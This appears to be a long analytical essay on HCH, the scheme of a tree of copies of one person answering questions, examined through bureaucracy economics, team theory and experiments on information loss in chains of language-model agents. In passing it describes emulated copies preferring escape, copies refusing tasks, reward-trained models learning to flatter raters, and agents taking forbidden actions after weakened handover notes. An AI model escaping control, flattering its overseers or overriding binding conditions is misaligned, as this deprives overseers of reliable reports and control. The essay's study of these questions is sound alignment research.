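The estimate from He is far more pessimistic. An agent that received a single search result carried it into its next step 57 per cent of the time, and in a separate set of records agents understood about 94 per cent of their instructions. Multiplying these gives 54 per cent for each added level, so 0.4 per cent of the findings would remain after nine levels. That is surely too low for HCH, because the estimate counts dropping a useless search result as a loss. The 57 per cent figure also comes from agents reading search results, not other agents' reports. He acknowledges both problems.

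### Language models in a chain

Other researchers have repeated Bartlett's experiments with language models, so that the same "person" can retell a text a hundred times. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate texts out of English and back a hundred times. One news story was about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off his lorry and wrote off a car worth £50,000. When the other language was Thai, a bus had been fined $50,000 in the story by the tenth round, and by the hundredth a small car was receiving compensation after a collision with a rock had caused an explosion.

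The rate of decay depended heavily on the conditions. Facts survived much better through French than through Thai. When the chain mixed both languages and two models, only about 6 per cent of the statements still matched the original after ten rounds. Mohamed and colleagues slowed the loss by giving stricter instructions and making the models' choice of words less random. At the least random setting, accuracy slipped in the first two rounds and then held steady. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) tested the effect of removing an earlier experiment's instruction to pass a message on "as accurately as possible". In chains of fifteen agents, the message's meaning decayed faster without those words.

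These were translations by small models, and HCH does not require anyone to translate. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) is a closer comparison. They asked a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to share the important parts of a text with the next agent. They ran a 195-word article about a library renovation through 100 such steps, repeated the whole chain 100 times, and tracked 26 details. On average, 8.8 details (34 per cent) survived, and the text shrank to about 50 words.

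Nearly all the loss came in the first twenty steps, after which the number of details settled at about nine. Williamson's formula cannot produce this pattern, because a value of *a* low enough to match the first twenty steps, about 0.95, would leave almost nothing after a hundred. The chain seems to reduce a text to a core that the model then passes on reliably. The name of the city always survived. Percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt were mostly gone within one to three steps, so even a tree with only a few levels would lose most of them.

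Ghafouri and Ferrara also started chains from ten texts about artificial sweeteners that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 steps, all ten expressed about the same moderate confidence. A parent reading such a report could not tell whether the evidence behind it was strong or weak.

A theorem helps explain why texts settle like this. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a 2007 proof by Griffiths and Kalish about Bayesian learners, who combine what they observe with what they already expect. If each learner sees only what the previous one produced, the chain ends up at the expectations the learners started with. Results with actual language models are more varied. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), some chains of rephrasings kept drifting while others fell into short cycles.

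If copies of Hugh behave anything like those learners, their messages will drift towards what Hugh would have assumed anyway. This drift would tend to preserve the buyer's long-standing tastes but lose the new wish about the walk to school, which no copy expects. The parts of a message that differ from what the copies already believe are the most likely to disappear, though they most need to survive.

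A requirement can also stay in the message but lose its force. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents office tasks with an unmet condition, such as a security review that someone must approve before a document goes out. A reviewing agent identified the problem every time. In one example, the handover note still mentioned the approval but described it as a formality, and the next agent tried to send the document. When a model compressed the findings through several simulated stages, 97.2 per cent of the notes no longer presented the condition as binding, and the agents who received them chose a forbidden action 31.9 per cent of the time. The experiment was strict, because those agents were instructed not to let mere caveats stop them.

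Sun and colleagues repaired a set of damaged notes by restoring only four items: the instruction to stop, the missing condition, the person who could resolve it, and a safe alternative. Agents then recognised the obstacle 99.2 per cent of the time, up from 6.2 per cent, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2 per cent to none. But the researchers already knew what the notes had lost, and in HCH somebody would have to notice the loss before they could repair it.

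### Summaries of summaries

Clearer instructions help when the writer already knows what to say, but in research a copy often has to hand over work it doesn't yet fully understand. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested such handovers with 56 small computer games whose rules the player has to discover. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight lives and remembered everything. In a second, eight agents played one life each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. That was enough space for a designer to state all the rules of any of the games.

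All six models did worse in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent was about where the single agent had been after four lives, and for the other two the chain did worse still. Liu then varied what the agents could read. These are the scores of one strong model, out of 5, in the ten games where its loss was greatest:

| Arrangement | Average score in lives 5–8 |
|---|---|
| Each note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
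| Each note written from the full record of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| No notes; each new agent reads the full record | 4.29 |
| One agent plays all eight lives | 4.24 |

The bottom two rows support Zhu's claim that a chain of copies in HCH can do the work of one person thinking for a long time. Replacing the agent caused no loss as long as the new one could read everything. Most of the damage came from writing each summary from the previous one. Letting the writer see the full record recovered 70 per cent of the loss for this model and 82 per cent for another, with notes no longer than before. Asking for evidence, for revisions or for a list of open questions made little difference.

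Liu attributes the loss to rules that a player can only discover by comparing several lives. A writer who has seen one life doesn't know which observations will matter, so it leaves them out of the note and no later agent can put them together. There was almost no loss in games that a model could work out within two lives. HCH should therefore lose little on easy questions and most on those at the edge of what Hugh can understand. Christiano hoped a ten-level tree could get from no calculus to general relativity, which is as close to that edge as any example in the debate.

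Liu recommends keeping the full record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. Strong HCH could do this by passing a pointer to the record, but a copy that spent its whole fifteen minutes reading at 250 words a minute would get through only 3,750 words. That might cover the notes of a few dozen copies. To use the notes of thousands, it would have to ask its children to read them and report back, and their reports would again be summaries.

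## Do copies of one person want the same thing?

Williamson's control loss can happen without any conflict of interest, but real organisations have many such conflicts. Some employees would rather not work, and some departments ask for more money than they need. If copies of Hugh have no such conflicts, HCH avoids many of the problems of bureaucracies.

The *principal-agent problem* is economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone to act for you when their interests differ from yours and they know things you don't. The principal is the person who wants something done, such as an employer or a lawyer's client, and the agent is the person who does it. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) reduces the problem to two difficulties: the agent's preferences differ from the principal's, and the principal can measure the agent's performance only imperfectly.

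If the principal can verify what the agent did, a fixed wage for doing the right thing is enough, even if the agent would prefer to do something else. An agent who doesn't mind risk can rent the business and keep whatever it earns, as some taxi drivers rent their cabs. Such a driver has every reason to work well when nobody is watching. But most people mind risk, so employers compromise by tying part of the pay to a measured result. This encourages effort but exposes employees to bad luck, and they want compensation for that.

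Work is hard to measure in HCH because a parent copy cannot watch a child copy work, and it often asks a question because it couldn't judge the answer unaided. The parent also has no wages to offer. HCH therefore depends on the copies wanting the same thing to begin with.

### What officials want

In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) assumes that officials pursue their own interests at least part of the time. They want power, income, prestige, security and convenience, but they also want to do excellent work and serve the public. Downs sorts them into five types. *Climbers* want more power, income and prestige, while *conservers* want to keep what they have. The other three types combine self-interest with loyalty. *Zealots* are loyal to a narrow policy, *advocates* to an organisation, and *statesmen* to society as a whole.

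Downs predicts that officials will interpret orders to suit themselves, their section or their favourite policy, and that those at the top will get an overly optimistic picture of what happens at the bottom. Over many levels, these distortions again add up to control loss, but here self-interest is a cause.

In *The Vote Motive*, the economist Gordon Tullock gives the example of James Smith, who is due for promotion to department head although Charles Brown would do the job better. Tullock doubts that Smith will tell his superiors this. He thinks the best simple approximation is that Western bureaucrats maximise the size of their bureau, because growth brings promotion, influence and nicer offices. Bureaucrats also know more about their costs than the politicians who fund them, and can make any saving as painful as possible. When the US customs service's budget was cut, the civil servant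 in charge laid off every customs inspector in the country and nobody else.

### What a copy could gain

HCH isn't a bureau by Downs's definition. Like a bureau, it is large and does not sell its output in a market. But most of a bureau's staff also depend on it for their income, and it promotes them according to how well they perform, whereas the copies in HCH are neither paid nor promoted. Downs traces officials' ambition to this system of promotion, because people who depend on their superiors for promotion adjust their behaviour to get it.

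A copy cannot work for its reputation either, because it has no future employer. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* describes Holmström's theory of *career concerns*, in which people on a fixed wage work hard to show the job market that they are good. Without a job market to impress, a copy has one less reason to flatter its parent, but it also lacks a common reason to make an effort.

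Rivalry over credit should disappear too. In an Econlib essay on Tullock's work, Stefanie Haeffele and Anne Hobson describe officials who take credit for a colleague's work, or refuse to help one, to gain an advantage over their peers. Copies of Hugh have no advancement to compete for. Another Econlib essay presents Tullock's argument that managers of large firms tolerate inefficient staff because sacking people they like is unpleasant and the managers don't keep the savings. Copies of Hugh have no friendships to protect, so a parent in HCH can discard a poor answer without upsetting someone it has to work with again.

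A copy gains no status from having thousands of copies beneath it, so it has no reason to build an empire, but it might still ask for too much work. Downs proposed a law that requests for a free service always rise to exhaust the provider's capacity. Even a conscientious copy with no ambition might order an extra check on every answer, because it gives up nothing to get one. In a ten-level tree, if every copy asked twice as many questions, the bottom level would be 512 times as large. Ideal HCH has unlimited labour, but in any real version somebody has to pay for the computers. Downs observes that agencies ration free services with delays and lengthy forms, and HCH's designers would also need some way to limit requests.

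Tullock adds that people generally dislike hard work. Looking up burglary rates is dull, but no copy does it for more than fifteen minutes or remembers having done it for 5,999 other neighbourhoods. Every copy can also start from a moment when Hugh was rested. The designers can't so easily remove Hugh's attitude to dull work. An office with a few careless clerks also has careful ones, but if Hugh cuts corners on a certain kind of question, every copy who receives that kind of question will probably cut the same corners.

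Survival is the strongest selfish motive a copy could have. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers emulations, software models that mimic a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. An efficient way to use an emulation would be to save it at its most productive moment, copy it for each short task, and delete each copy afterwards. This is very close to weak HCH. Shulman expects emulations that care mainly about themselves to prefer escape.

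A copy who knows it has fifteen minutes to live may well care more about surviving than about house prices. But HCH only needs the answers that Hugh would give, and designers can choose the circumstances in which he gives them. They could imitate Hugh on an ordinary afternoon, when he answers questions for fifteen minutes and then goes home. In that situation he has no reason to fear the end of the fifteen minutes, so an accurate prediction of his answers would contain no attempts to escape.

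### The case for a common purpose

Collman argues that copies of one person share all their non-selfish values, so if they are trying to achieve something in the world, they are all trying to achieve the same thing. In strong HCH, they could also adopt whatever form of organisation they thought best, without having to overcome vested interests.

Real organisations work to get a weaker version of the agreement that copying one person provides automatically. According to Downs, a bureau is easier and cheaper to run if its members have similar goals, so bureaus recruit selectively and promote ideologies. They seldom try to change people's deepest goals, because doing so is risky and expensive, and many avoid tasks that would require such deep agreement.

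Shulman thinks this could transform large organisations. He calls a group of related emulations a *superorganism* if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Its managers could test one emulation exhaustively in staged situations to learn its loyalties, then copy its saved state billions of times to staff a bureaucracy, an army or a police force. Each copy would work only briefly before a fresh one replaced it, so that experience would not have time to change its values. Weak HCH has this safeguard built in.

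Wei Dai made a similar argument about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). Companies tend to stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. If all the workers were AGIs that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, the company would avoid nearly all the costs of differing values, including monitoring staff and trades that fail because one side knows more than the other. Wei Dai sees no reason, considering only economic output, why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything.

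The workers in that company are all loyal to one boss. Copies of Hugh may not share a loyalty like this, because people who are exactly alike can still each put themselves first.

The economist Robin Hanson raised another doubt in *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman. Values tend to be closely shared within a brain or a small team, but much less so within a species or a nation. As the parts of a large system adapt to their own circumstances, their values may change, and detecting and correcting these changes could take a lot of resources. Deleting every copy after a short time would prevent such changes, but then no copy could become better at its particular job than the general-purpose original.

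Weak HCH makes that tradeoff, and fifteen minutes is very little time for anyone's values to change. Values have more opportunity to change in strong HCH, where a parent can consult the same child through a long series of exchanges. Designers might also train one version of Hugh to judge neighbourhoods and another to check legal documents. They would get better answers, but the same person would no longer fill every post. Hanson also doubts that shared values help much with coordination, even where they exist.

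### Wishes about "me"

Suppose Hugh wants a cure for malaria and also wants to be rich. Two copies of him would want the same outcome for malaria, but if each thinks "I want to be rich", they want different outcomes, because "I" refers to a different copy in each case. That wish could make them rivals. This is why Collman's argument covers only non-selfish values.

Shulman distinguishes a person's *copy-descendants*, who are that person's future selves, from *copy-siblings*, who come from the same original. He cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. But the survey asked only about descendants, and the copies in HCH are siblings, since each starts from Hugh's state before the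 question arrived. A parent is not its child's future self, so a child that cared only about its own future would have no reason to help it.

Shulman also describes a way to reduce this problem. Suppose A is about to become two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both. A will want B and C to care equally about each other, because each would then look after the other. So even a rather selfish Hugh would have a reason to train himself to be generous towards his copies if he knew he was about to become the model for HCH.

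Whether the house-buyer's copies want the same thing depends on who each wish is about. A copy who researches Eastfield will never live there, so its wish for a pleasant garden gives it no stake in the decision. The wish for "my child" to walk to school also refers to the speaker, but every copy means the same child. Copies should therefore work wholeheartedly on the school question, whereas on the garden they would be doing a favour for someone very like themselves. Most people would probably do such a favour for fifteen minutes, and Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, predicts that emulations of one person will trust each other more than people now trust their families or identical twins.

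Even if the copies all agree with each other, they may not answer the question. Collman describes HCH as a sovereign (something that acts on its own judgement) that serves as an oracle (a device for answering questions) only if it wants to. When Wentworth imagined a tree of his own copies, he pictured most of them politely refusing to take part, and thought the output would probably be something like "lol nope".

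If one copy in HCH finds a good reason to refuse a task, the others are likely to agree, whereas in an ordinary office some employees would do the work even if others refused. This hardly matters to the house-buyer, who is asking copies of themselves and would presumably accept their reasons. It matters more if a company or government consults a tree of Hughs, because the copies share Hugh's aims but not necessarily the client's. Even if shared values remove the principal-agent problem between levels of the tree, there can still be one between the tree and its user.

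### Loyalty to the task

Copies can take sides without being selfish. Hanson expects emulations to feel secure in belonging to their clan of copies, and to put most of their energy into identifying with their particular job, team and associates. He also expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly. Downs's advocates behave similarly. They judge fairly between proposals within the organisation they are loyal to, but are highly partisan when that organisation conflicts with outsiders.

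The copy in charge of Eastfield has spent its entire existence on Eastfield and may start to hope that the buyer chooses it. Another copy may feel the same about a neighbourhood across town. If both reports are slightly and equally generous, the better neighbourhood still ranks higher. But the buyer may also want to know whether to move at all, and both reports make moving look better than it is.

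A copy has little time to grow attached to a neighbourhood in fifteen minutes, and the copies who compare neighbourhoods have no reason to prefer either one. The parent can also avoid asking a copy to represent a neighbourhood. If the parent asks "What would we dislike about living in Eastfield?", the copy can be loyal to the task of finding drawbacks instead. Partisanship is therefore probably a minor problem in weak HCH, though it could grow in strong HCH if one copy handled Eastfield through many rounds of questions.

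### Reflexes and mixed feelings

Wentworth argues that people conceal evidence against their own answers by reflex, and that they would keep doing so in HCH. This tendency requires neither selfishness nor loyalty. If copies could run experiments, they would tend to avoid tests they expected to prove them wrong. If an answer failed, they would tend to blame a subquestion elsewhere in the tree. Hugh would bring these habits from ordinary life, where being wrong in front of other people often has bad consequences.

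Wei Dai objected that everyone in existing institutions has an incentive to claim more credit than they deserve, so experience of those institutions can't show how much trouble would remain without that incentive. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people each. Most people there seemed to share the company's goal and not to be manipulating who got credit, but the start-ups still had plenty of coordination problems.

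This evidence is useful, but it doesn't isolate the reflex from other causes. The employees still had salaries and reputations, as Wentworth partly concedes, and start-ups have many other reasons to coordinate badly. A reflex without a motive is plausibly weaker and easier to correct than one with a motive. Someone who has nothing to lose will usually list the weak points of an answer when asked. Hugh also knows his own habits, so a parent can ask for the weak points every time. But the parent has the same reflex, and may leave half of an honest list out of its own report.

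The last objection is that one person doesn't have a single, consistent set of values for the copies to share. Collman thinks internal conflict is likely to be a problem for HCH, though choosing the right person might avoid it. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of whether institutions run by AI could preserve their values indefinitely, says that people seem to store their values as scattered heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. If so, a question may activate only some of them.

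Suppose one copy has to decide whether the family can afford Eastfield, and another whether they would be happy there. The first spends fifteen minutes on mortgage payments and becomes cautious. The second thinks about parks and neighbours and becomes enthusiastic. Both report sincerely, and they disagree much as a finance department and a design department might. Someone choosing a house alone would also feel both ways, but over several weeks they would get used to the conflict and form a view of how much the money mattered. In HCH, a third copy has to settle the disagreement from two short reports.

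That copy can at least see the disagreement. A parent that asked only whether Eastfield was affordable would get the cautious answer and might take it for Hugh's considered opinion. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests consulting several copies, informing them in different ways, and having them discuss the decision. The parent could do this by wording one question several ways. If the answers change with the wording, the parent has learned that Hugh is undecided. A majority vote would be less helpful. It can cancel random differences between copies, but if most wordings mention money, most votes will come from cautious Hughs.

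### Trained imitations

Iterated amplification would replace the copies with a model trained to imitate Hugh, and the model's motives might differ from his. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that developers could eventually build AI systems that pursue an intended goal more single-mindedly than people do, since most people also want things like survival and status. Developers could also test such systems in a great many simulated situations. But the paper acknowledges that in 2023 people knew less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling one another.

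A close imitation of Hugh would have roughly his virtues and habits. That changes if developers reward a model for answers that people approve of, as in max-HCH, because approval can then act as promotion does in an office. Haeffele and Hobson explain that when supervisors have no clear measure of performance, they promote people for other things, including flattery and popularity, and their staff learn to conform. If training strengthens whatever earned high ratings, a model can learn to flatter and conform too, even without ambition.

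Rewards can also bring back the problem with the word "me". Suppose developers run thousands of instances of one model and reward each according to how highly its parent rates its answer. The instances are identical, but each has learned to seek a high rating for its own answer. The instance that reports on Eastfield's safety would then do best by sounding thorough and certain, even if admitting doubt would help the buyer more. Developers could instead reward every instance according to the rating of the final answer. The instances would then share the goal of winning the buyer's approval, but the buyer gives that approval before living in the house.

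## How much would a shared goal fix?

People disagree about how much it would help if every copy of Hugh wanted the same thing. In 2022 Wentworth posted a deliberately one-sided attack on HCH and similar schemes, which he said conveyed his intuitions more than his considered judgement. In the comments, Wei Dai asked why the failures of human organisations should carry over to one whose members share a goal and whose labour is free.

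### The argument about firms

Wei Dai argues from economics, which has several theories of why large firms exist and why markets waste resources. According to Wei Dai, all of them assume that people have different interests. Without that assumption, most of the waste in the theories would disappear, and they would no longer explain why anyone works for a large firm instead of as an independent contractor, or why monopolies do any harm.

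Wentworth had read some of the same literature but drew a different lesson. He thinks a major limit on organisations is *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which contributions led to a good or bad result. Economists usually treat this as a matter of incentives, since an employer wants to reward the right people, but Wentworth thinks the information is at least as important. If the house-buyer moves to Eastfield and regrets it, somebody has to find out which of about 192,000 copies went wrong before the next search can go better, and the copies' good intentions don't help much with that. His evidence again comes from working at small start-ups with well-meaning staff.

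Wentworth made the same argument about prices. A high price for copper rewards people who supply it, but it also lets a factory manager see that copper has become scarce, without knowing which mine has closed. A manager devoted entirely to the public good would need that information just as much. Wentworth saw a gap in economic theory because economists use conflicting goals to explain prices, which would be useful even if everyone shared the same goal. Another commenter pointed out that Austrian school economists had long described prices as a way of spreading a calculation across many people. Wentworth replied that he didn't usually see this in economists' mathematics.

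### Prices among friends

Ben Pace, who works on the team that runs LessWrong, gave two examples from his own life. Early in the covid pandemic, he and his housemates often spent hours each week negotiating rules, such as whether they could eat takeaway food after heating it in the oven for twenty minutes. They later replaced the rules with a charge. Each housemate estimated the risk of an outing in microcovids (one microcovid is a one-in-a-million chance of catching covid) and paid the house a dollar for each microcovid. The housemates had trusted each other to be honest all along, but the charge still greatly reduced the negotiating.

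Pace's colleagues also sometimes name a price for staying late or moving to another desk. At times he felt sure that a request was worthwhile, then heard a much higher price than he expected and discovered a drawback he hadn't thought of.

Neither example cleanly tests a shared goal, because the housemates, though honest, each had their own outings to protect, and a colleague who moves desks keeps the money. The price was partly a way to settle who should bear a cost, which copies with a single goal wouldn't need to settle. But they would still need the information it gave about how much something mattered to others. Even a housemate who cared only about the welfare of the whole house would have to know how much one microcovid mattered to the others before deciding whether to go to a party.

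The house-buyer could use a price in this way by telling every copy that each minute off the walk to school is worth £2,000. A copy comparing a house in Eastfield with one that is £15,000 cheaper but ten minutes further from school could then work out that the Eastfield house is better by £5,000. Thousands of copies could make the same tradeoff without asking anyone, and a number is easy to pass on accurately. But this works only for wishes that the buyer has thought of and can put a price on, so the copy that noticed the four-lane road would still have no reason to mention it.

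Wei Dai didn't dispute Pace's examples, but doubted they were a serious problem for HCH. Finding out what something costs another person takes a lot of work, and HCH in theory has an infinite tree of free labour to do it. Conflicting interests cause a different kind of loss, because people misstate their costs to get a better deal and some trades that would benefit both sides never happen. Wei Dai was not very confident of this and was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but thought Wentworth had not explained why a shared goal and unlimited labour would not be enough.

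Wentworth's partial answer was that firms can already buy more coordination. If extra coordinators kept paying for themselves, he would expect firms to spend more on them than on anything else. Since most do not, the benefit of adding coordinators probably falls quickly. But he noted that managers decide whom to hire, and they may avoid coordinators who would compete with them for influence. Copies of Hugh have no such rivalry, so the budgets of real firms are poor evidence about HCH. Another commenter suggested devoting 90 or even 99 per cent of the tree to supervising and improving the rest. Wentworth replied that HCH would have to do this work itself, and that the work looked about as hard as the alignment problem.

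### One payoff, separate information

Wei Dai's description fits most but not all economic theories of organisation. One exception is the *theory of teams*, which the economist Jacob Marschak began in the 1950s and set out with Roy Radner in their 1972 book *Economic Theory of Teams*. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as a group of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. Pratt and Zeckhauser, in *Incentive-Based Decentralization*, note that members of a team automatically have an incentive to cooperate. Their remaining problem is the difficulty and cost of passing on information, which is the situation Wei Dai asked about.

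A team problem starts with the state of the world, *s*, which nobody fully knows. Each member *i* observes some part of it, written η*ᵢ*(*s*). Each member also has a rule, δ*ᵢ*, that gives an action for everything the member might observe. The whole team receives one payoff, *ω*, which depends on everybody's actions and on the state of the world. The problem is to choose all the rules together so that the expected payoff is as high as possible:

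maximise E[*ω*(δ₁(η₁(*s*)), …, δ*ₙ*(η*ₙ*(*s*)), *s*)].

This expression has no term for what an individual member wants. The problem is hard because the best action for one member depends on what the others do, and they act on facts the first member can't see.

A team can get stuck even when there is nothing to find out. Suppose two copies are reporting on the cost of living in two neighbourhoods. Method A counts everything, including commuting and heating, while method B counts only the mortgage. Their parent can compare the reports only if both use the same method, and the comparison is more useful with method A. The payoffs to the team are:

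| | Second copy uses A | Second copy uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First copy uses A** | 10 | 0 |
| **First copy uses B** | 0 | 6 |

If both copies use B, the team gets 6. Both would prefer the 10 they would get from A, but if either switches alone, the team gets 0. Team theorists call such a combination *person-by-person optimal*, because no member can improve the result alone. If the first copy thinks the second will use A with probability *p*, it expects 10*p* from A and 6(1 − *p*) from B, so it should choose A only if *p* is above 3/8. Similarly, a well-meaning office can keep a bad filing system for years because any department that adopted a better one alone could no longer coordinate with the rest. Radner proved in 1962 that this cannot happen in a certain class of problems, where payoffs change smoothly and have a single peak, but that class does not include a choice between two methods.

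Copies have an advantage here because two who receive the same question in the same words will reason in the same way. Each can expect the other to make the same choice, so they only have to compare 10 with 6. This similarity is a disadvantage when the copies need to do different things. For example, two copies might have to search two rooms, with a payoff of 10 for choosing different rooms and 0 for choosing the same one. If they reason identically, they get 0, but if each tosses a coin, they get 5 on average. A parent who foresees the problem can prevent it by telling one copy to take the left-hand room.

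Parents could in principle write rules for everything. Pratt and Zeckhauser describe a central authority that works out what each member might observe, then specifies what messages they should send and what they should do. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts Radner's early result that a set of simple linear rules is best if the uncertainties follow a bell curve and costs are quadratic. But in general the best rules can be extremely hard to find. Tsitsiklis and Athans later proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for large cases. In HCH, the central authority is a copy with fifteen minutes. It can ask other copies to design the rules, but those copies are also a team that needs rules.

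### A price as a message

The mathematics that Wentworth missed exists. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, studied prices among managers who want to maximise the same total output. One manager controls a scarce resource and knows how much there is. Each of the others runs an enterprise and knows two facts about its production that nobody else can see. Groves and Radner ignored incentives and compared the managers to computers that an engineer programs for the good of the whole system.

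They calculated the best possible result under four arrangements. In the first, the managers do not communicate. In the second, everybody learns everything. In the third, the resource manager announces the supply and the enterprise managers send back complete reports. In the fourth, the resource manager announces a price and each enterprise manager replies only with the amount they would demand at that price.

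The price and the demands produced as good a result as the complete reports. Each manager's reply combines two private facts into one number, which is all the resource manager needs. Knowing everything is still better, but the percentage lost by using prices shrinks to zero as the number of enterprises grows.

This supports Wentworth's view that prices are useful even without a conflict of interest. It also supports HCH, because it shows that a very short message can sometimes replace a long one. However, a tree of copies should not simply imitate a market. In the best arrangement Groves and Radner found, managers use the price as information but do not maximise profit at any price common to all of them. The exact result also depends on output being a quadratic function, and on everyone knowing beforehand what kind of number to send. People trying to prove a conjecture usually don't know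 this, though they might if they were choosing between houses.

In a 1991 model by Geanakoplos and Milgrom, how well managers can divide a budget depends on which cost figures are available to them. *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) illustrates the model with managers dividing a budget among many shops, where each manager can read only three numbers besides their own allocation. If a single figure summarising the costs of each division is available, *r* managers can divide the budget perfectly among 2*r* + 1 shops, so a thousand managers could serve 2,001 shops. If managers can see only the figures for individual shops, the one at the top learns about a few shops and has to guess about the rest. Geanakoplos and Milgrom found that balanced hierarchies then have a limited useful size.

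This is a fairly good answer to Wei Dai's question. Unlimited labour provides any number of readers, but the copy at the top can still read only what fits into fifteen minutes. If a short summary contains everything the top copy needs, a shared goal and unlimited labour are nearly enough. The disagreement is then about how often such summaries exist, and Wentworth thinks problems that divide so cleanly are rare.

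### Why more staff cannot remove delay

In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), Radner also studied how long a hierarchy takes to reach a decision. He represented managers as processors of limited capacity and judged a hierarchy by the number of managers it needs and the delay between receiving information and carrying out a decision.

Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, describe his fastest design for choosing the best of *N* alternatives with *P* managers. Each manager goes through an equal share of the alternatives and keeps the best one so far, which takes *N*/*P* units of time. Half the managers then hand their winners to the other half, who compare them with their own. The number of managers still at work keeps halving until one is left, which takes another log₂ *P* units. The total time is

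*N*/*P* + log₂ *P*.

For 64 alternatives, the formula gives:

| Managers | Time for own share | Time for combining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 32 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 64 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

Beyond 32 managers, doubling the staff saves no time. The buyer's 6,000 neighbourhoods would take at least fourteen steps however many copies took part. At fifteen minutes a step, free labour could cut the time from 1,500 hours for one copy working alone to a minimum of three and a half hours.

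Schulte and Grüner then allowed the managers to make mistakes. The managers all have the same preferences and ability, and each comparison has the same chance of going wrong. Radner's design still produced better decisions than the two evenly balanced hierarchies they compared it with, whatever the error rate, so how the managers are organised matters even when they all want the same thing. Suppose eight managers choose among 56 alternatives and get one comparison in ten wrong. By Schulte and Grüner's method, they pick the best alternative 49 per cent of the time in Radner's design and 44 per cent of the time if seven of them report to the eighth.

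They also found that adding levels to Radner's design makes decisions better as well as faster, because each alternative then has to win fewer comparisons to be chosen. This is the opposite of Williamson's control loss, because these managers pass up the winning alternative intact, while Williamson's pass up a shortened account. A tree of copies should do better on questions where it can send up a candidate for others to inspect, such as a house or a proof, than on questions where it can only send up an impression.

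Delay does harm if the facts change while people are still deciding. In an example of Van Zandt's, a head office allocates supplies to *n* shops using figures that are 4 + log₂ *n* periods old by the time it acts, so with 1,024 shops they are 14 periods old. If the firm creates 32 divisions of 32 shops, each division can act on figures only 9 periods old, but the head office has to wait for the divisions, and its own figures are 18 periods old. When managers work for nothing, the firm's size has no limit, but the head office's decisions become less valuable as the firm grows. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, describe this as old information crowding out recent information. They set it against two advantages of size, spreading risks and sharing information and costs.

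HCH mostly avoids this problem because its questions are usually about things that change slowly, such as neighbourhoods, or not at all, such as mathematical conjectures, so a slow answer is as good as a fast one. The problem would return if somebody used a deep tree to run an electricity grid or respond to a cyberattack.

### Nobody more expert to ask

Firms also use hierarchy so that a few experts can help many workers. In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano published a model in which workers learn to solve common problems and pass the others up to people who know more. The model contains no conflict of interest. The firm has managers because training everyone to solve rare problems would cost too much.

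In an invented example, an office has fifty clerks who each handle one case a day, and they can settle forty of the fifty cases. The other ten go to a supervisor, who needs a tenth of a day for each and so has a full day's work. If the supervisor can settle three-quarters of them, two or three a day go on to a specialist. A specialist who works at the same speed can serve four such offices, so two hundred clerks can rely on rare knowledge that only one person had to acquire.

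If copies of Hugh filled all these posts, the arrangement would be useless, because the supervisor and the specialist wouldn't know how to settle a case that the clerk couldn't. HCH sends hard questions down to more people with the same knowledge, instead of up to fewer people who know more, as Garicano's firm does. The copies can make progress only by dividing the question or looking something up, so adding more of them doesn't help when the answer depends on a fact that none of them knows or can find.

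On the other hand, Garicano's hierarchy exists because training people is costly, and copying changes that cost. A firm that wanted two hundred specialists would have to train two hundred people. HCH's designers could train Hugh once and start every copy from the trained version, so they should give him a far better education than any firm gives its clerks. But Hugh has limited time to learn, so he still can't master tax law, number theory and road safety.

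A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested that the "human" in HCH could be a small team instead of one person, and could differ between levels. This would make experts available to consult, but it would weaken the guarantee that everyone wants the same thing, and the experts would have to learn to understand one another. Despite these drawbacks, one generalist is unlikely to be the better choice for technical questions.

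### One language for everybody

Economists have also modelled the effort it takes people to understand one another. In 2007 Jacques Crémer, Garicano and Andrea Prat described a firm's language as a code that sorts events into a limited number of words. Someone who hears a word that covers several events has to spend time finding out which one it refers to. A good code therefore has precise words for common events and vague words for rare ones. Departments deal with different events, so each would prefer its own code, but they need a common one to work together.

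Suppose a repairs department meets four kinds of fault and has only two words for them. The first fault accounts for 70 per cent of cases and each of the others for 10 per cent. The best code uses one word for the first fault and the other word for the remaining three. On average, a word then leaves 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 possibilities to check. In a second department, the fourth fault is the common one, so the best code gives that fault its own word. If the two departments have to share a code, the best one uses each word for two faults. Both departments then have 2 possibilities to check, 25 per cent more than with their own codes.

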